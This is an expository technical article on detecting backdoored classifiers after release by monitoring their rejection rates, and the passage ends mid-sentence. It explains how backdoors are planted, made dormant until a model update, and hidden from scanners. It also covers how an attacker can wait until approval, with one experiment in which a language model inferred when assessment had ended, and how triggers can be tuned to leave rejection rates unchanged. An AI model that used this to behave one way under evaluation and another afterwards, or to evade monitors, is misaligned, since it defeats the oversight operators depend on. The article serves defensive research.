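# Detecting backdoors that become active after release by monitoring a classifier's outputs and rejections

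## Backdoors, the option to reject, and what the output log shows

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it may label an email "spam" or "not spam", or a photographed road sign "stop" or "speed limit". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a classifier so that it gives an output the attacker has chosen whenever the input contains a certain pattern or meets a certain condition, called the *trigger*. The classifier behaves normally on other inputs, so the attacker can wait to use the backdoor until an organisation has tested the classifier, released it and come to rely on it.

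Some classifiers can also decline to label an input. If such a classifier declines inputs that carry the backdoor's trigger at a different rate than ordinary inputs, the share of declined inputs will change once the attack begins. The classifier's operator can monitor that share without knowing any correct labels. Researchers have separately studied backdoored models, rules for declining inputs, and statistical alarms for a changing rate. No published experiment appears to combine all three, so the evidence comes from work on each part and from monitors built for similar purposes.

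### Planting and using a backdoor

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg gave the best-known demonstration of a backdoor. They worked with a traffic-sign classifier and 8,612 pictures of American road signs in three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied some of the stop-sign pictures, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the sign in each copy, and changed the copy's label from "stop" to "speed limit". They then trained the classifier with these copies added to the training set. Training reduces the classifier's error on all the pictures, so it learned both to classify signs and to label stop signs with the square as "speed limit".

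*Clean accuracy* is the share of inputs without the trigger that the backdoored model labels correctly. For the sign classifier it was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network the same researchers trained without a backdoor. The *attack success rate* is the share of inputs with the trigger to which the model gives the attacker's chosen label. Here it was 90.3%. Both figures were higher when the trigger was a flower sticker, at 90.2% and 93.7%. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

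When comparing published attack success rates, it matters whether the test set includes the target class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) excludes it. If the target class is "speed limit", a speed-limit sign with a trigger sticker should be classified that way anyway, so counting it would inflate the success rate. The usual definition also assumes that the classifier never rejects an input. If it can, an attack can succeed only if the classifier accepts the triggered input.

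*Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes three ways an attacker can introduce a backdoor: the victim trains on a dataset the attacker supplied, rents training from a platform the attacker controls, or adopts a finished model the attacker built. Each gives the attacker more control than the one before and leaves the defender with less. A defender who downloads a dataset can still clean it, but one who calls a finished model over the internet sees only its inputs and outputs.

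A trigger can be harder to notice than a sticker. Attackers have blended faint noise into whole images, warped images slightly, and generated a different trigger for each image. An operator who looks through the incoming images may see nothing wrong, which is one reason to look at the outputs.

### A classifier that may decline

The ability to decline is the *reject option*, and each use of it is a rejection. A rejected input typically goes to a person or to a slower procedure. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give the standard formal definition, which has three parts. A predictor h assigns a class to each input x. A score g assigns x a number that expresses confidence in that prediction. A cut-off τ turns the score into a decision:

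- if g(x) ≥ τ, the classifier outputs the class h(x);
- if g(x) < τ, it rejects x.

The score and the cut-off together form the *rejection rule*. A popular score is the largest probability that the network assigns to any class. With that score and a cut-off of 0.9, the rule would have accepted the photographed stop sign with the Post-it note, since the network gave its wrong answer with 95% confidence.

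Two quantities measure how well a classifier with a reject option performs. *Coverage* is the share of inputs that it accepts. *Selective risk* is the share of accepted inputs that it misclassifies (or the average loss over accepted inputs, if some errors are worse than others). *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) applies both to language models, measuring how many questions the model answers and how often those answers are wrong.

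Rejecting more inputs can lower selective risk, but it also lowers coverage. Suppose the sign classifier receives 1,000 clean signs and, at its 89.3% clean accuracy, would label 893 correctly and 107 wrongly. The rejection rule then rejects the 50 signs with the lowest scores, for a coverage of 95%. If the score ranked signs perfectly, all 50 would be misclassified signs, leaving 57 errors among the 950 accepted signs, a selective risk of 6.0%. Even with a perfect score, the rule would have to reject 107 signs to remove every error. Real scores rank inputs imperfectly. If only 30 of the 50 rejected signs were errors, 77 errors would remain and the selective risk would be 8.1%.

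The best cut-off depends on the losses assigned to errors and rejections. C. K. Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), is to reject an input whenever the expected loss from the best label exceeds the loss from rejecting. If a wrong label has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of 0.2, the classifier should reject whenever its best label is less than 80% likely to be right.

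Costs are often hard to state, so an operator may prefer to maximize coverage under a limit on selective risk, or to minimize selective risk while keeping a minimum coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that these two formulations and the cost-based one lead to the same kind of rule, which compares the expected loss on the input with a cut-off. This is useful for monitoring because the operator can largely choose the *baseline rejection rate*, r0, which is the share of clean inputs that the rule rejects, or one minus the coverage on clean inputs. Setting the cut-off for 95% coverage sets r0 at about 5%, subject to sampling error in the data used to choose the cut-off.

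In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish *ambiguity rejection*, for inputs in a region where the model cannot reliably tell the classes apart (such as a sign too blurred to read), from *novelty rejection*, for inputs unlike anything in the training data (such as a foreign sign). A standard neural network's class probabilities support only ambiguity rejection; novelty rejection needs some measure of distance from known data. Whether an input counts as novel therefore depends on who supplied those data. A stop sign with a yellow square is not novel relative to a training set into which the attacker put hundreds of such signs, but it may well be novel relative to clean pictures that the operator collected.

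### The model, the input and the stream

People who speak of "detecting a backdoor" may have any of three questions in mind:

- Is this model backdoored?
- Is this input triggered?
- Has the stream of inputs begun to contain triggered inputs?

The model is fixed, so a defender can take as long as necessary to determine whether it contains a backdoor. Methods for doing this examine the model's weights or internal activity, or search for a pattern that would make the model assign many inputs to one class. A positive answer holds for as long as the model is in use, even if the trigger never appears. A model with a *dormant backdoor*, one whose trigger has not yet appeared in any input, still counts as backdoored.

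A test for triggered inputs checks each input separately while the classifier is in use. *TED++* (2025) compares this kind of test to a firewall, and *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) places it between the user and the model, where it has access to both inputs and outputs. STRIP, a well-known example, alters an input in harmless ways and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously stable. A rejection rule can serve as such a test, even if it was not designed to detect triggers.

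An *alarm* is the monitor's signal that the stream of inputs has changed. It is based on many inputs together, so the evidence can be strong even when no single input provides much of it. Suppose a rule rejects 5% of clean inputs and 20% of triggered ones. One rejection is then weak evidence of a trigger, and most triggered inputs pass. But if enough triggered inputs arrive, the rejection rate will stay above its usual level for as long as the attack lasts. An alarm does not identify which inputs contain the trigger, and it does not prove that the model has a backdoor, because the rate can also change with the weather, the camera or the mix of users.

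Most work on backdoors has addressed the model or the single input. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on defences and sorts the tasks of a defence into finding malicious samples, finding backdoored models and removing backdoors. It recognises "online" defences, which work while the model runs, but does not include deciding when a stream has changed among the tasks.

Miller, Wang and Kesidis made the closest early argument for treating detection as a separate task in *When Not to Classify* (2017), though they were writing about attacks other than backdoors. They considered inputs altered to fool an honestly trained model, and attackers who copy a model by sending it thousands of random queries. They argued that detecting an attack is often more useful than labelling the attacked input correctly. A self-driving car that detects an attack on its vision, for example,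 can slow down, pull over and wait for instructions. They also observed that many random queries should be "jointly improbable" under normal conditions. The same reasoning supports monitoring a stream of queries, although the detector they went on to build judges one image at a time.

### What the operator can log without true labels

After release, correct labels usually arrive late or not at all, and without them the operator cannot compute accuracy, selective risk or attack success. The lack of labels is a greater handicap against backdoors than against less targeted attacks. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes poisoning that degrades a model on all inputs, which ordinary performance metrics usually reveal, from backdoor poisoning, which affects only a small set of inputs. Even if the operator obtained labels for a random sample of inputs, few of those inputs might contain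 the trigger.

That leaves the operator with the outputs, and can log the predicted class, the confidence and any rejection for each input. Most research on defences assumes that the defender also has some clean inputs. Running these through the classifier shows what each signal looks like without an attack.

Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2020) note in *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* that most studied attacks have a single target class, so triggered inputs increase the number of predictions for that class. Suppose the sign classifier sees 1,000 signs a day, 300 of them stop signs, and the attacker puts stickers on 30 of those. At a 90.3% success rate, the classifier reads about 27 of them as speed-limit signs, and "stop" readings fall by nearly as many. Ordinary daily variation may hide this change, but a lasting rise in one class paired with a fall in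 another is a fairly specific clue. An attacker can avoid leaving this clue by using an "all-to-all" attack, in which the trigger shifts each class to the next one. If the classes are about equally common, their totals hardly change. Gu and colleagues also built a version of the sign attack that sends each triggered sign to a random wrong class.

The confidence score behind each decision carries more detail than the decision itself. Triggered inputs could raise the typical score if the model responds to the trigger as firmly as it did to the Post-it note, or lower it if the trigger and the rest of the image favour different classes. Either shift can happen entirely on one side of the cut-off. For example, if the cut-off is 0.6 and a group of inputs moves from 0.85 to 0.95, the rejection rate doesn't change. An operator who has the scores should keep them, but some providers may return only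 labels.

Rejection is a cruder signal than the score because it reduces each input to a yes or a no. However, it is easy to count, the operator largely chose its baseline, and it remains available when the classifier returns only a label or a rejection. Whether triggered inputs raise the rejection rate, lower it or leave it unchanged depends on the rejection rule and the backdoor. Rejected inputs also tend to reach a person. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing web pages that passed uncertain inputs to security analysts. Among 4,600 such inputs, researchers identified 100 that attackers had manipulated, mostly by simple cropping, masking or blurring. These attacks involved no backdoor, but they show that attack inputs can be rejected and may be a small share of all rejections, here about one in 46. The count excludes any manipulated pages that the detector accepted with confidence.

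The design of the reject option determines whether the three signals are available together. In some systems the rejector filters inputs before they reach the predictor, so a rejected input never receives a predicted class. Hendrickx and colleagues list the saved computation as an advantage of this design. An operator who wants to know which class the predictor would have assigned to each rejected input has to run the predictor on those inputs anyway.

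### Errors about an input and errors about the stream

Rejections apply to single inputs and alarms to the whole stream, so their errors have to be defined separately. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, describe the errors of a rejection rule in terms of hypothesis testing. A false rejection turns away an input that the classifier would have labelled correctly, and a false acceptance lets through one that it labels wrongly. For a rule meant to catch triggers, a false rejection is instead a rejected clean input, and a false acceptance is an accepted triggered one. Rejecting a badly blurred stop sign with no sticker is therefore sensible if the aim is accuracy but a mistake if the aim is to catch triggers. In either case, a monitor of the stream should count that rejection as part of the background, r0.

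A *false alarm* is an alarm raised when no triggered inputs are arriving. The opposite error is an alarm that comes late or never comes after an attack begins. These errors occur at quite different rates from errors on individual inputs. With r0 at 5% and 1,000 signs a day, the classifier rejects about 50 clean signs daily. If every rejection raised an alarm, the operator would get about 50 false alarms a day. A monitor that counts rejections might raise an alarm at 90 in a day but not at 52, so it can run for a long time without a false alarm even though the classifier rejects clean signs every hour.

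The operator therefore has to set both the cut-off τ for inputs and the alarm threshold for the stream, and the two are not independent. Lowering τ so that staff have fewer rejections to handle also lowers r0, which changes the false-alarm rate of an alarm threshold chosen for the old baseline. Setting one threshold well also can't make up for every failure of the other. A car that accepts a single stickered stop sign may drive through the junction, and an alarm that needs a few hundred inputs will come too late for that car, though perhaps in time for the rest of the fleet.

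## Why a backdoor can stay hidden until release

A classifier's accuracy on clean inputs is a poor indicator of whether it has a backdoor, so an organisation that wants to find one before release has to try possible triggers or examine the model's parameters (the numbers learned during training). How well either method works depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor and when it becomes active.

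### When the backdoor starts to work

In the most familiar case, the attacker plants the backdoor during training, and it works from the day the organisation receives the model. A tester who stuck a yellow square on a stop sign would have exposed the backdoor in the road-sign classifier that Gu and colleagues built, but testers do not know which trigger to try. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could later sell customers advice on which small details of an application to change, such as the last digits of the amount, to get it approved. The bank's spot checks are unlikely to include such an application. If one ordinary application in a million met the trigger condition, a test on 10,000 applications would have about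 a 1% chance of containing one, and a single wrong answer among 10,000 would hardly stand out.

Some backdoors do not work until the owner updates the model. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (Shin and Park, 2024) describes one such attack, called DeferBad. Shin and Park planted backdoors in image classifiers and then suppressed them, so that the classifiers labelled even triggered images correctly. They deliberately made the suppression fragile, so that when the owner later fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further on new clean data), the backdoor usually came back without further action by the attacker. The table gives attack success rates for a small patch trigger on two standard image datasets, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes).

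| Network | Images | After planting | At delivery | After the owner's update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 97.1% | 0.1% | 94.1% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 96.7% | 0.0% | 93.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | CIFAR-10 | 97.4% | 0.5% | 86.1% |
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 99.8% | 0.5% | 32.7% |
| VGG16 | Tiny ImageNet | 98.5% | 0.2% | 27.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Tiny ImageNet | 99.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

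The attack is less reliable on Tiny ImageNet, the harder collection, and in one case it failed completely. With an invisible trigger that differs from image to image, the attack's success rate after the update ranged from 49% to 85% on CIFAR-10 and from 17% to 82% on Tiny ImageNet. Still, at delivery even a tester who knew the trigger would have found almost nothing. Neural Cleanse, a well-known program that searches a model for a possible trigger, gave the suppressed CIFAR-10 model an anomaly score of 0.67, compared with 0.78 for a clean model and 4.02 for an ordinary backdoored one. One of the other detection methods that Shin and Park tried retained some ability to flag the suppressed model.

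DeferBad complicates rejection monitoring because its backdoor begins to work when the model is updated. The update changes the model, so the operator has to measure the baseline rejection rate r0 again at the same time. An operator who measures it on live inputs instead of a saved set of clean ones may include triggered inputs in the new baseline.

An attacker can also insert a backdoor into a system that is already running. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales, Mao and colleagues, 2020) showed that an intruder with high-level access to the computer can do this by overwriting a small part of the model's parameters in memory. Even if the organisation tested the original model well, the results no longer apply to the model in use. Since the attack requires a break-in, ordinary computer security is the natural first defence. The attack may also change the model's outputs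 on clean inputs. The paper counted an attack as effective if it worked on more than 90% of triggered inputs and reduced accuracy on clean inputs by no more than five percentage points. A drop of that size could well change the rejection rate before any triggered input arrives.

### Approval followed by an attack

Whichever route the attacker takes, the system behaves well until someone approves it and misbehaves later. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculated how much harm this pattern permits, whatever statistical test the assessor uses. Singh's subject is robots and AI agents that an outside attacker can interfere with, but the argument is general. It divides the system's operation into trials, each of which either ends in a harmful event or does not. The theorem has five premises:

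1. The attacker learns of the approval before the next opportunity to act.
2. The approval is irrevocable, so nothing that happens later can cancel it.
3. The system then operates without inspection.
4. As long as the attacker does nothing, everything the assessor can observe follows the same joint probability distribution as it would with no attacker. It is not enough for the average error rate to match, because the order and combination of outcomes must match too.
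5. After the approval the attacker still has access, and can make a harmful event occur with probability v in each trial.

The proof compares the assessment of a system whose attacker waits until approval to act with the assessment of a system that has no attacker. In both assessments, the assessor sees the same observations and makes the same random choices, so both systems are approved at the same moment. The attacker can then act freely, because later observations don't count toward the assessment. Adapting the tests to earlier results or picking them at random doesn't help the assessor, because the tests would still be the same in both assessments.

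From this Singh derives a minimum for the expected excess harm, which is the average number of harmful events beyond those that would have happened anyway:

excess ≥ H(v − p_clean)(1 − γ)

Here H is the number of trials that the approval allows without inspection, and v is the probability of a harmful event in a trial under attack. The probability of such an event without an attack is p_clean, which must be smaller than v. The assessor may fail to approve an unattacked system with probability at most γ. Without this limit, the assessor could avoid permitting any harm by never approving anything.

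Singh illustrates the setting with p_clean = 0.225, v = 0.9 and H = 40. Suppose also that γ = 0.05, so the assessor approves at least 95% of unattacked systems. The excess is then at least 40 × (0.9 − 0.225) × 0.95 = 25.65 harmful events. At exactly 95% approval, the expected number of harmful events after approval would be 34.2 with the attacker and 8.55 without.

The formula does not include the length of the assessment. More testing supports a stronger claim about the system as it was during the test, but it can take many trials. Singh calculates that when the normal event rate is 45%, ruling out a rise of just one percentage point would take about 22,900 trials on average. Running all of them would leave the minimum excess unchanged, provided that unattacked systems still passed as often and still ran uninspected afterwards.

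A person attacking a classifier usually controls only some of its inputs. The *trigger share* π is the fraction of all incoming inputs that carry the trigger, and a is the probability that a triggered input causes a harmful event. The excess v − p_clean then equals π(a − p_clean), so it shrinks in proportion to π. If a = 0.9, π = 3% and the other rates are unchanged, the minimum is about 0.77 events in 40 inputs, or 19 in 1,000. An attacker can make up for a small share over a long deployment, because the total excess also grows in proportion to H.

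A dormant backdoor easily meets the requirement that a waiting attacker leave no trace, if the comparison is with the same classifier receiving no triggered inputs. An attacker who sends no triggered inputs changes nothing in the classifier's behaviour that an assessor could record. Singh also tested whether attackers can exploit the period after approval, using a simulated banking assistant. Singh took 48 histories that had all ended in approval and continued each one with and without an attack. The assistant violated its security goals in 96 of 192 tasks under attack and in none of the 191 usable tasks without one. The attack came through the assistant's tools and involved no classifier or backdoor, so the result supports the general pattern of attackers exploiting the period after approval but gives no rate for backdoors.

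The attacker may not need to be told about the approval. In another of Singh's experiments, a language model directing the attack received only unreliable hints about whether the assessment was over. Its average estimate of the probability that approval had already happened was 0.07 during the assessment and 0.74 afterwards. An attacker targeting a classifier usually wouldn't need to infer this, because a classifier's release is often public.

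With continued monitoring, the premise that the system operates without inspection no longer holds. If an alarm can also stop the system, the approval is no longer irrevocable. Both changes are necessary, because an alarm that nobody can act on does not restrict the attacker. Singh also constructs a monitor with a proven limit on excess harm, but it requires a trustworthy record of which trials ended in a harmful event. An operator without correct labels lacks this record and must use a substitute such as the rejection rate. Another option is to remove the attacker's access after approval. This may be feasible for a system inside a company, but hardly for a camera that reads road signs, because anyone can put a sticker on a sign.

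### Limits on inspecting the model

Singh's assessor observes only how the system behaves. Someone who has the model's parameters, and perhaps its training data, might find evidence that no behavioural test would produce. Two groups of theoretical results show, for different reasons, that there are limits to what this access can reveal.

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) studied a setting in which a fair coin flip decides whether an attacker poisons the training set. A detector is any procedure that uses the trained model and some clean examples to decide whether the training set was poisoned. They proved that if training examples can take infinitely many values, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than guessing. This holds even if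 the detector is also given the training set and the exact distribution of clean data.

The minimum training set size at which a universal detector could exist has been calculated for data with a finite number of possible values. With an error rate of 10%, and clean and poisoned data that overlap by at most 0.1%, CIFAR-10 would need at least 10^3697 training images, but it has 50,000. Iris, a small table of flower measurements, would need about ten examples.

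A simplified case shows where such enormous numbers come from. Suppose clean images are drawn uniformly at random from all possible images, and the attacker draws poisoned ones uniformly at random from a small secret subset. Either training set would look like a list of unrelated images until an image repeated, and a repeat is extremely unlikely with so many possible images.

Pichler and colleagues' result depends on the assumption that the defender knows nothing about the attacker. The detector must therefore work for every pair of clean and poisoned data distributions that differ by enough, including an attack designed against that detector. In practice, photographs are far from arbitrary, and many attackers reuse familiar kinds of trigger. They accept that detection can work in specific situations, and a defender who knew both distributions could apply a standard statistical test. The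 result suggests that anyone who offers a detector should state which attacks it is for. Pichler and colleagues also extend the result to detectors that check single inputs for triggers, so no rejection rule can catch every conceivable trigger either.

A log of rejections avoids the problem of having too many possible values, because each entry has only two. Pichler and colleagues also proved that detection is possible when the number of values is small, given enough data and a sufficient difference between the two distributions. Their proof concerns training sets, but the same mathematics applies to a stream of independent outputs with a known baseline. If the classifier rejects triggered inputs exactly as often as clean ones, however, the two distributions are identical, and a log of any length contains no evidence of the attack.

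Goldwasser and colleagues base their limit on computation. They compare honest training with a dishonest procedure that produces a classifier and a secret key. Whoever holds the key can change the classifier's answer on almost any input by altering that input very slightly. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient program can tell which procedure produced the classifier. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

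How well a backdoor can be hidden depends on what the detector may examine. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to backdoor any classifier undetectably if the detector can only submit inputs and read the outputs, assuming that secure digital signatures exist. If the detector can also read every parameter and all the training data, they prove undetectability for two simple kinds of network. One is based on *random Fourier features*, which means it transforms its input using fixed random numbers and trains only the layer after that. These proofs assume that no efficient program can solve certain mathematical problems, including some used in cryptography, and that a malicious trainer controls the random numbers used in training.

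*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to the pre-trained image classifiers that people download. The proof relies on the hardness of Sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint pattern that affects only a few of many noisy measurements. It compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original with random noise added, not with the original itself.

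Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, put no limit on the detector's computing power. Their backdoor works only in a restricted class of deep networks with a fixed random first layer. Its key lets the holder find two very different inputs that produce nearly the same output, unlike a backdoor triggered by a sticker on a stop sign. Honestly trained networks in this class also contain such pairs, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them efficiently. The dishonest trainer knows where one kind of pair is. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the 2022 backdoor for random Fourier features. An outsider without the key can efficiently do better than the key's holder, so the key gives less power than it seems to.

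Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) implemented that design in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. In their main test, the real key changed 86.9% of the classifier's answers, while a made-up key changed 48.9%, about what chance would produce. None of six statistical tests distinguished the backdoored model from a clean one. Their networks took at most 128 numbers as input, and they do not claim that the mathematical problem is hard at that size.

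Collins and colleagues' observation that the guarantee concerns a single snapshot of the model is more useful for monitoring. Someone who uses this backdoor adds the same offset to one input after another. If the operator keeps the inputs, Collins and colleagues note, repeated use "could in principle create a detectable pattern" even though the model looks clean. They did not test the idea, and it has difficulties. The operator doesn't have the original inputs to subtract from the altered ones, and a trigger that varies from input to input would leave no constant offset. Still, the guarantee does not cover what accumulates in the operator's logs once triggered inputs arrive. The proofs also do not establish whether the outputs in those logs would change enough to notice.

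### The record against known attacks

The impossibility results describe the worst possible attacker, and most known attacks are much weaker. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that reads only the parameters of a classifier's last layer. Training a classifier to assign triggered inputs to the attacker's chosen class tends to leave unusual values in that layer, and the scanner combines several measures of how unusual they are. In tests on more than 5,000 backdoored image classifiers, covering 12 network designs and 20 types of trigger, it flagged 97.17% of the backdoored models. It wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean models. Each scan took about a millisecond.

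The false-positive figure is valuable because almost all earlier studies of defences tested only backdoored models, according to Pichler and colleagues. The share of flagged models that have backdoors depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose a website hosts 10,000 classifiers and ten have backdoors. At these rates the scanner would flag nearly all of the ten, along with about 95 clean models, so only about one flagged model in eleven would have a backdoor. That list is short enough to examine more closely, but a flag alone would be poor grounds for an accusation. The scanner is fast enough for an owner to repeat the scan after every update and while the system is running, and a single inspection before release cannot replace these repeated scans. Yu and colleagues also considered running systems, and their tests included backdoors inserted by changing individual bits of a model's parameters.

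A scanner that works against known attacks may fail against an attacker who has studied it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) tested a method that identifies a word fragment of the trigger phrase from the parameters of small language models alone. It succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors. A related test at first wrongly flagged two of six clean models, but flagged none after Khilar corrected for differences in how much training had changed each model. Khilar then trained the backdoored model with a penalty for scoring highly on the method's own measure. After that, the method failed every time, while the backdoor still worked on every triggered prompt.

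Khilar also points out that the proofs of undetectability assume the attacker constructs the model's parameters, whereas many attackers can only slip poisoned examples into someone else's training data. The proofs don't cover these attackers, who may leave traces that inspection can find.

The broadest test of inspection so far is a multi-year programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that analysing parameters works best on smaller models and much less well on large and complex ones. Searching for the trigger itself remained more effective as models grew, but it needs far more computation. They also found "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that nobody planted. For example, a classifier that has learned to associate cows with grass may respond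 to grass much as a backdoored one responds to its trigger. A scanner that flags such a model has still found a weakness that an attacker could exploit. They advise organisations to combine several safeguards, including continuous monitoring for anomalous behaviour after deployment.

A defender can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. In their lecture notes *Backdoors in ML*, Vafa, Alam and Saalmann (2026) compare this to washing one's hands without knowing whether they have germs on them. One method classifies many copies of each input, each with random noise added, and takes the most frequent answer, which can cancel the effect of a very small trigger. More noise protects against larger triggers but makes the classifier less accurate on clean inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed the same defence and warn that a malicious trainer who knows how much noise to expect can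 prepare a trigger large enough to survive it.

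## How triggered inputs change the rejection rate

An ordinary backdoor often makes the classifier answer triggered inputs confidently, which can lower the rejection rate slightly, but a backdoor built to cause rejections can raise the rate a lot.

### The rate after the attack begins

Once an attack begins, a fraction π of the incoming inputs carry the trigger, and the rule rejects a share s of them. The other inputs are clean, and the rule still rejects a share r0 of those. The new rejection rate, r1, is the weighted average of the two:

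r1 = (1 − π)r0 + πs = r0 + π(s − r0)

A monitor that only counts rejections can measure the product π(s − r0), but not π and s separately. Suppose r0 is 5% and the rejection rate settles at 8%. Triggered inputs could make up 3.2% of the stream with the rule rejecting all of them, or 20% with the rule rejecting one in five. The operator can still calculate a minimum for π. Since s cannot exceed 100%, a rise of Δ in the rejection rate requires π to be at least Δ/(1 − r0), which is 3.2% here.

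The table applies the formula to a classifier that receives 1,000 road signs a day, 30 of them with a trigger (π = 3%), and rejects 5% of clean signs.

| Share of triggered signs rejected (s) | Expected rejections per day | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78.5 | +28.5 |
| 20% | 54.5 | +4.5 |
| 5% | 50.0 | 0 |
| 0% | 48.5 | −1.5 |

The daily count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about seven, so only the first of these changes would stand out within a day. When s equals r0, the rejection rate stays the same however many triggered inputs arrive.

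When r0 is small, triggered inputs can raise the rejection rate much more than they can lower it. The largest rise is π(1 − r0) and the largest fall is πr0, so when r0 is 5%, the largest rise is 19 times the largest fall. A backdoor that makes the classifier more confident therefore lowers the rejection rate only slightly, even if the rule never rejects a triggered input.

An operator who logs the scores can reduce this problem. The classifier keeps its real cut-off for decisions, and the monitor counts inputs that score below a second, higher one. If half of clean inputs and no triggered ones score below the second cut-off, the expected count drops from 500 to 485 a day. Relative to chance variation, that drop is more than four times as large as the drop from 50 to 48.5.

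The formula also assumes that the attacker's inputs replace a random selection of clean ones. An attacker who puts stickers only on stop signs replaces clean stop signs, which the rule may reject less often than signs in general. The overall rate then changes by π times the difference between s and the rejection rate on clean stop signs. If r0 is 5% and the rule rejects 2% of clean stop signs and 5% of stickered ones, the overall rate rises slightly even though s equals r0.

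### Why an ordinary backdoor can lower the rate

A network with an ordinary backdoor has learned from many examples that pair the same trigger with the same label. Genuine stop signs vary with the light, the angle and the dirt on them, but the yellow square hardly varies. Training raises the probability that the network assigns to the given label, so the network can become more confident in the speed-limit label when the square is present than when it is shown a real speed-limit sign. A rule that rejects low-confidence inputs would then accept most of the attacker's inputs.

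Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence Matters*, poisoned the CIFAR-10 image dataset and compared a network's confidence on the poisoned training images with its confidence on clean training images of the target class. As they added more poisoned images, both the attack success rate and the confidence on those images rose. When the attack succeeded 85% of the time, average confidence was 0.95 on poisoned images and 0.92 on clean ones. They then strengthened five kinds of attack until each succeeded more than 95% of the time. In all five, most poisoned images received clearly higher confidence than clean ones.

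Wang and colleagues also offer a supporting theorem, but it is weaker evidence than the measurements. The theorem bounds how much worse the backdoored network can do on clean data, and they argue only informally from that bound to attack success.

Other measures of uncertainty mostly give similar results. *PSBD* (2024) ran the network several times with random parts switched off and measured how much its predictions varied. Under most attacks on CIFAR-10, they varied much less for triggered training images than for clean ones. *Backdoor Smoothing* (2020) reports that small random changes to an input are less likely to change the network's answer when the input contains a trigger. A rule that rejects inputs with unstable predictions would therefore also tend to accept triggered inputs.

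None of these measurements is a rejection rate on triggered inputs after release. The confidence figures from *Confidence Matters* and the variation figures from *PSBD* come from images the network was trained on with the attacker's labels. It is also hard to estimate s from an average, because s depends on how many triggered inputs fall below the cut-off.

Many of those low scores can come from inputs on which the trigger fails. Suppose the trigger works on 90% of inputs, and the rule rejects only 1% of these. On the other 10%, the trigger and the rest of the image support different classes, and the rule rejects 40%. The rejection rate on triggered inputs, s, is then 0.9% + 4% = 4.9%. If the baseline rate r0 is 5%, the overall rejection rate hardly changes, even though the classifier is confident when the trigger works.

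Some backdoors lower a classifier's confidence on triggered inputs. In the *PSBD* experiments, predictions under one attack, Adaptive-Blend, varied slightly more for triggered images than for clean training images. *When Backdoors Speak* (2024) found a similar pattern in a backdoored language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. In the model's final layers, the probability of the most likely answer was significantly lower for triggered reviews than for clean ones. A rule that rejects inputs below a confidence cut-off could reject such inputs more often than clean ones, which would raise the rejection rate.

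The same backdoor can also raise the rejection rate under one rule and lower it under another. *BaDExpert* (2023) fine-tuned a copy of a backdoored classifier, and the copy tended to assign low confidence to the original's answers on triggered images and high confidence to its answers on clean ones. For one attack on CIFAR-10, the copy's scores ranked a triggered image as more suspicious than a clean one about 96% of the time. An operator who rejected inputs based on the copy's score could therefore see the rejection rate rise on triggered inputs, even if it would have fallen using the original classifier's confidence.

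An attacker who knows the rule may be able to keep s close to r0 or below it. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) shows that slight alterations to images can make an honestly trained model uncertain about familiar images or, with more difficulty, less uncertain about unfamiliar ones. The attacker might combine such alterations with the trigger, or build the backdoor with the rule in mind. *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods* (2024) proposes a backdoor attack on outlier detectors, which some rejection rules use to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

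### Backdoors that cause rejections

Some attackers want the classifier to reject inputs. A self-driving car that cannot read a sign reliably may hand control to its driver, and an app store may send a human reviewer every app it cannot classify reliably. An attacker who can force rejections can disable the car's automation or overload the reviewers.

*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) presents the first backdoors built with this aim. The system uses a *certifier*, a program that tries to prove that no small change to an image would alter the network's answer, and rejects the image if the proof fails. A small change alters each pixel by at most a fixed amount, called the radius, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Therefore, r0 is the share of clean images without a proof, and s is the share of triggered images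 without one.

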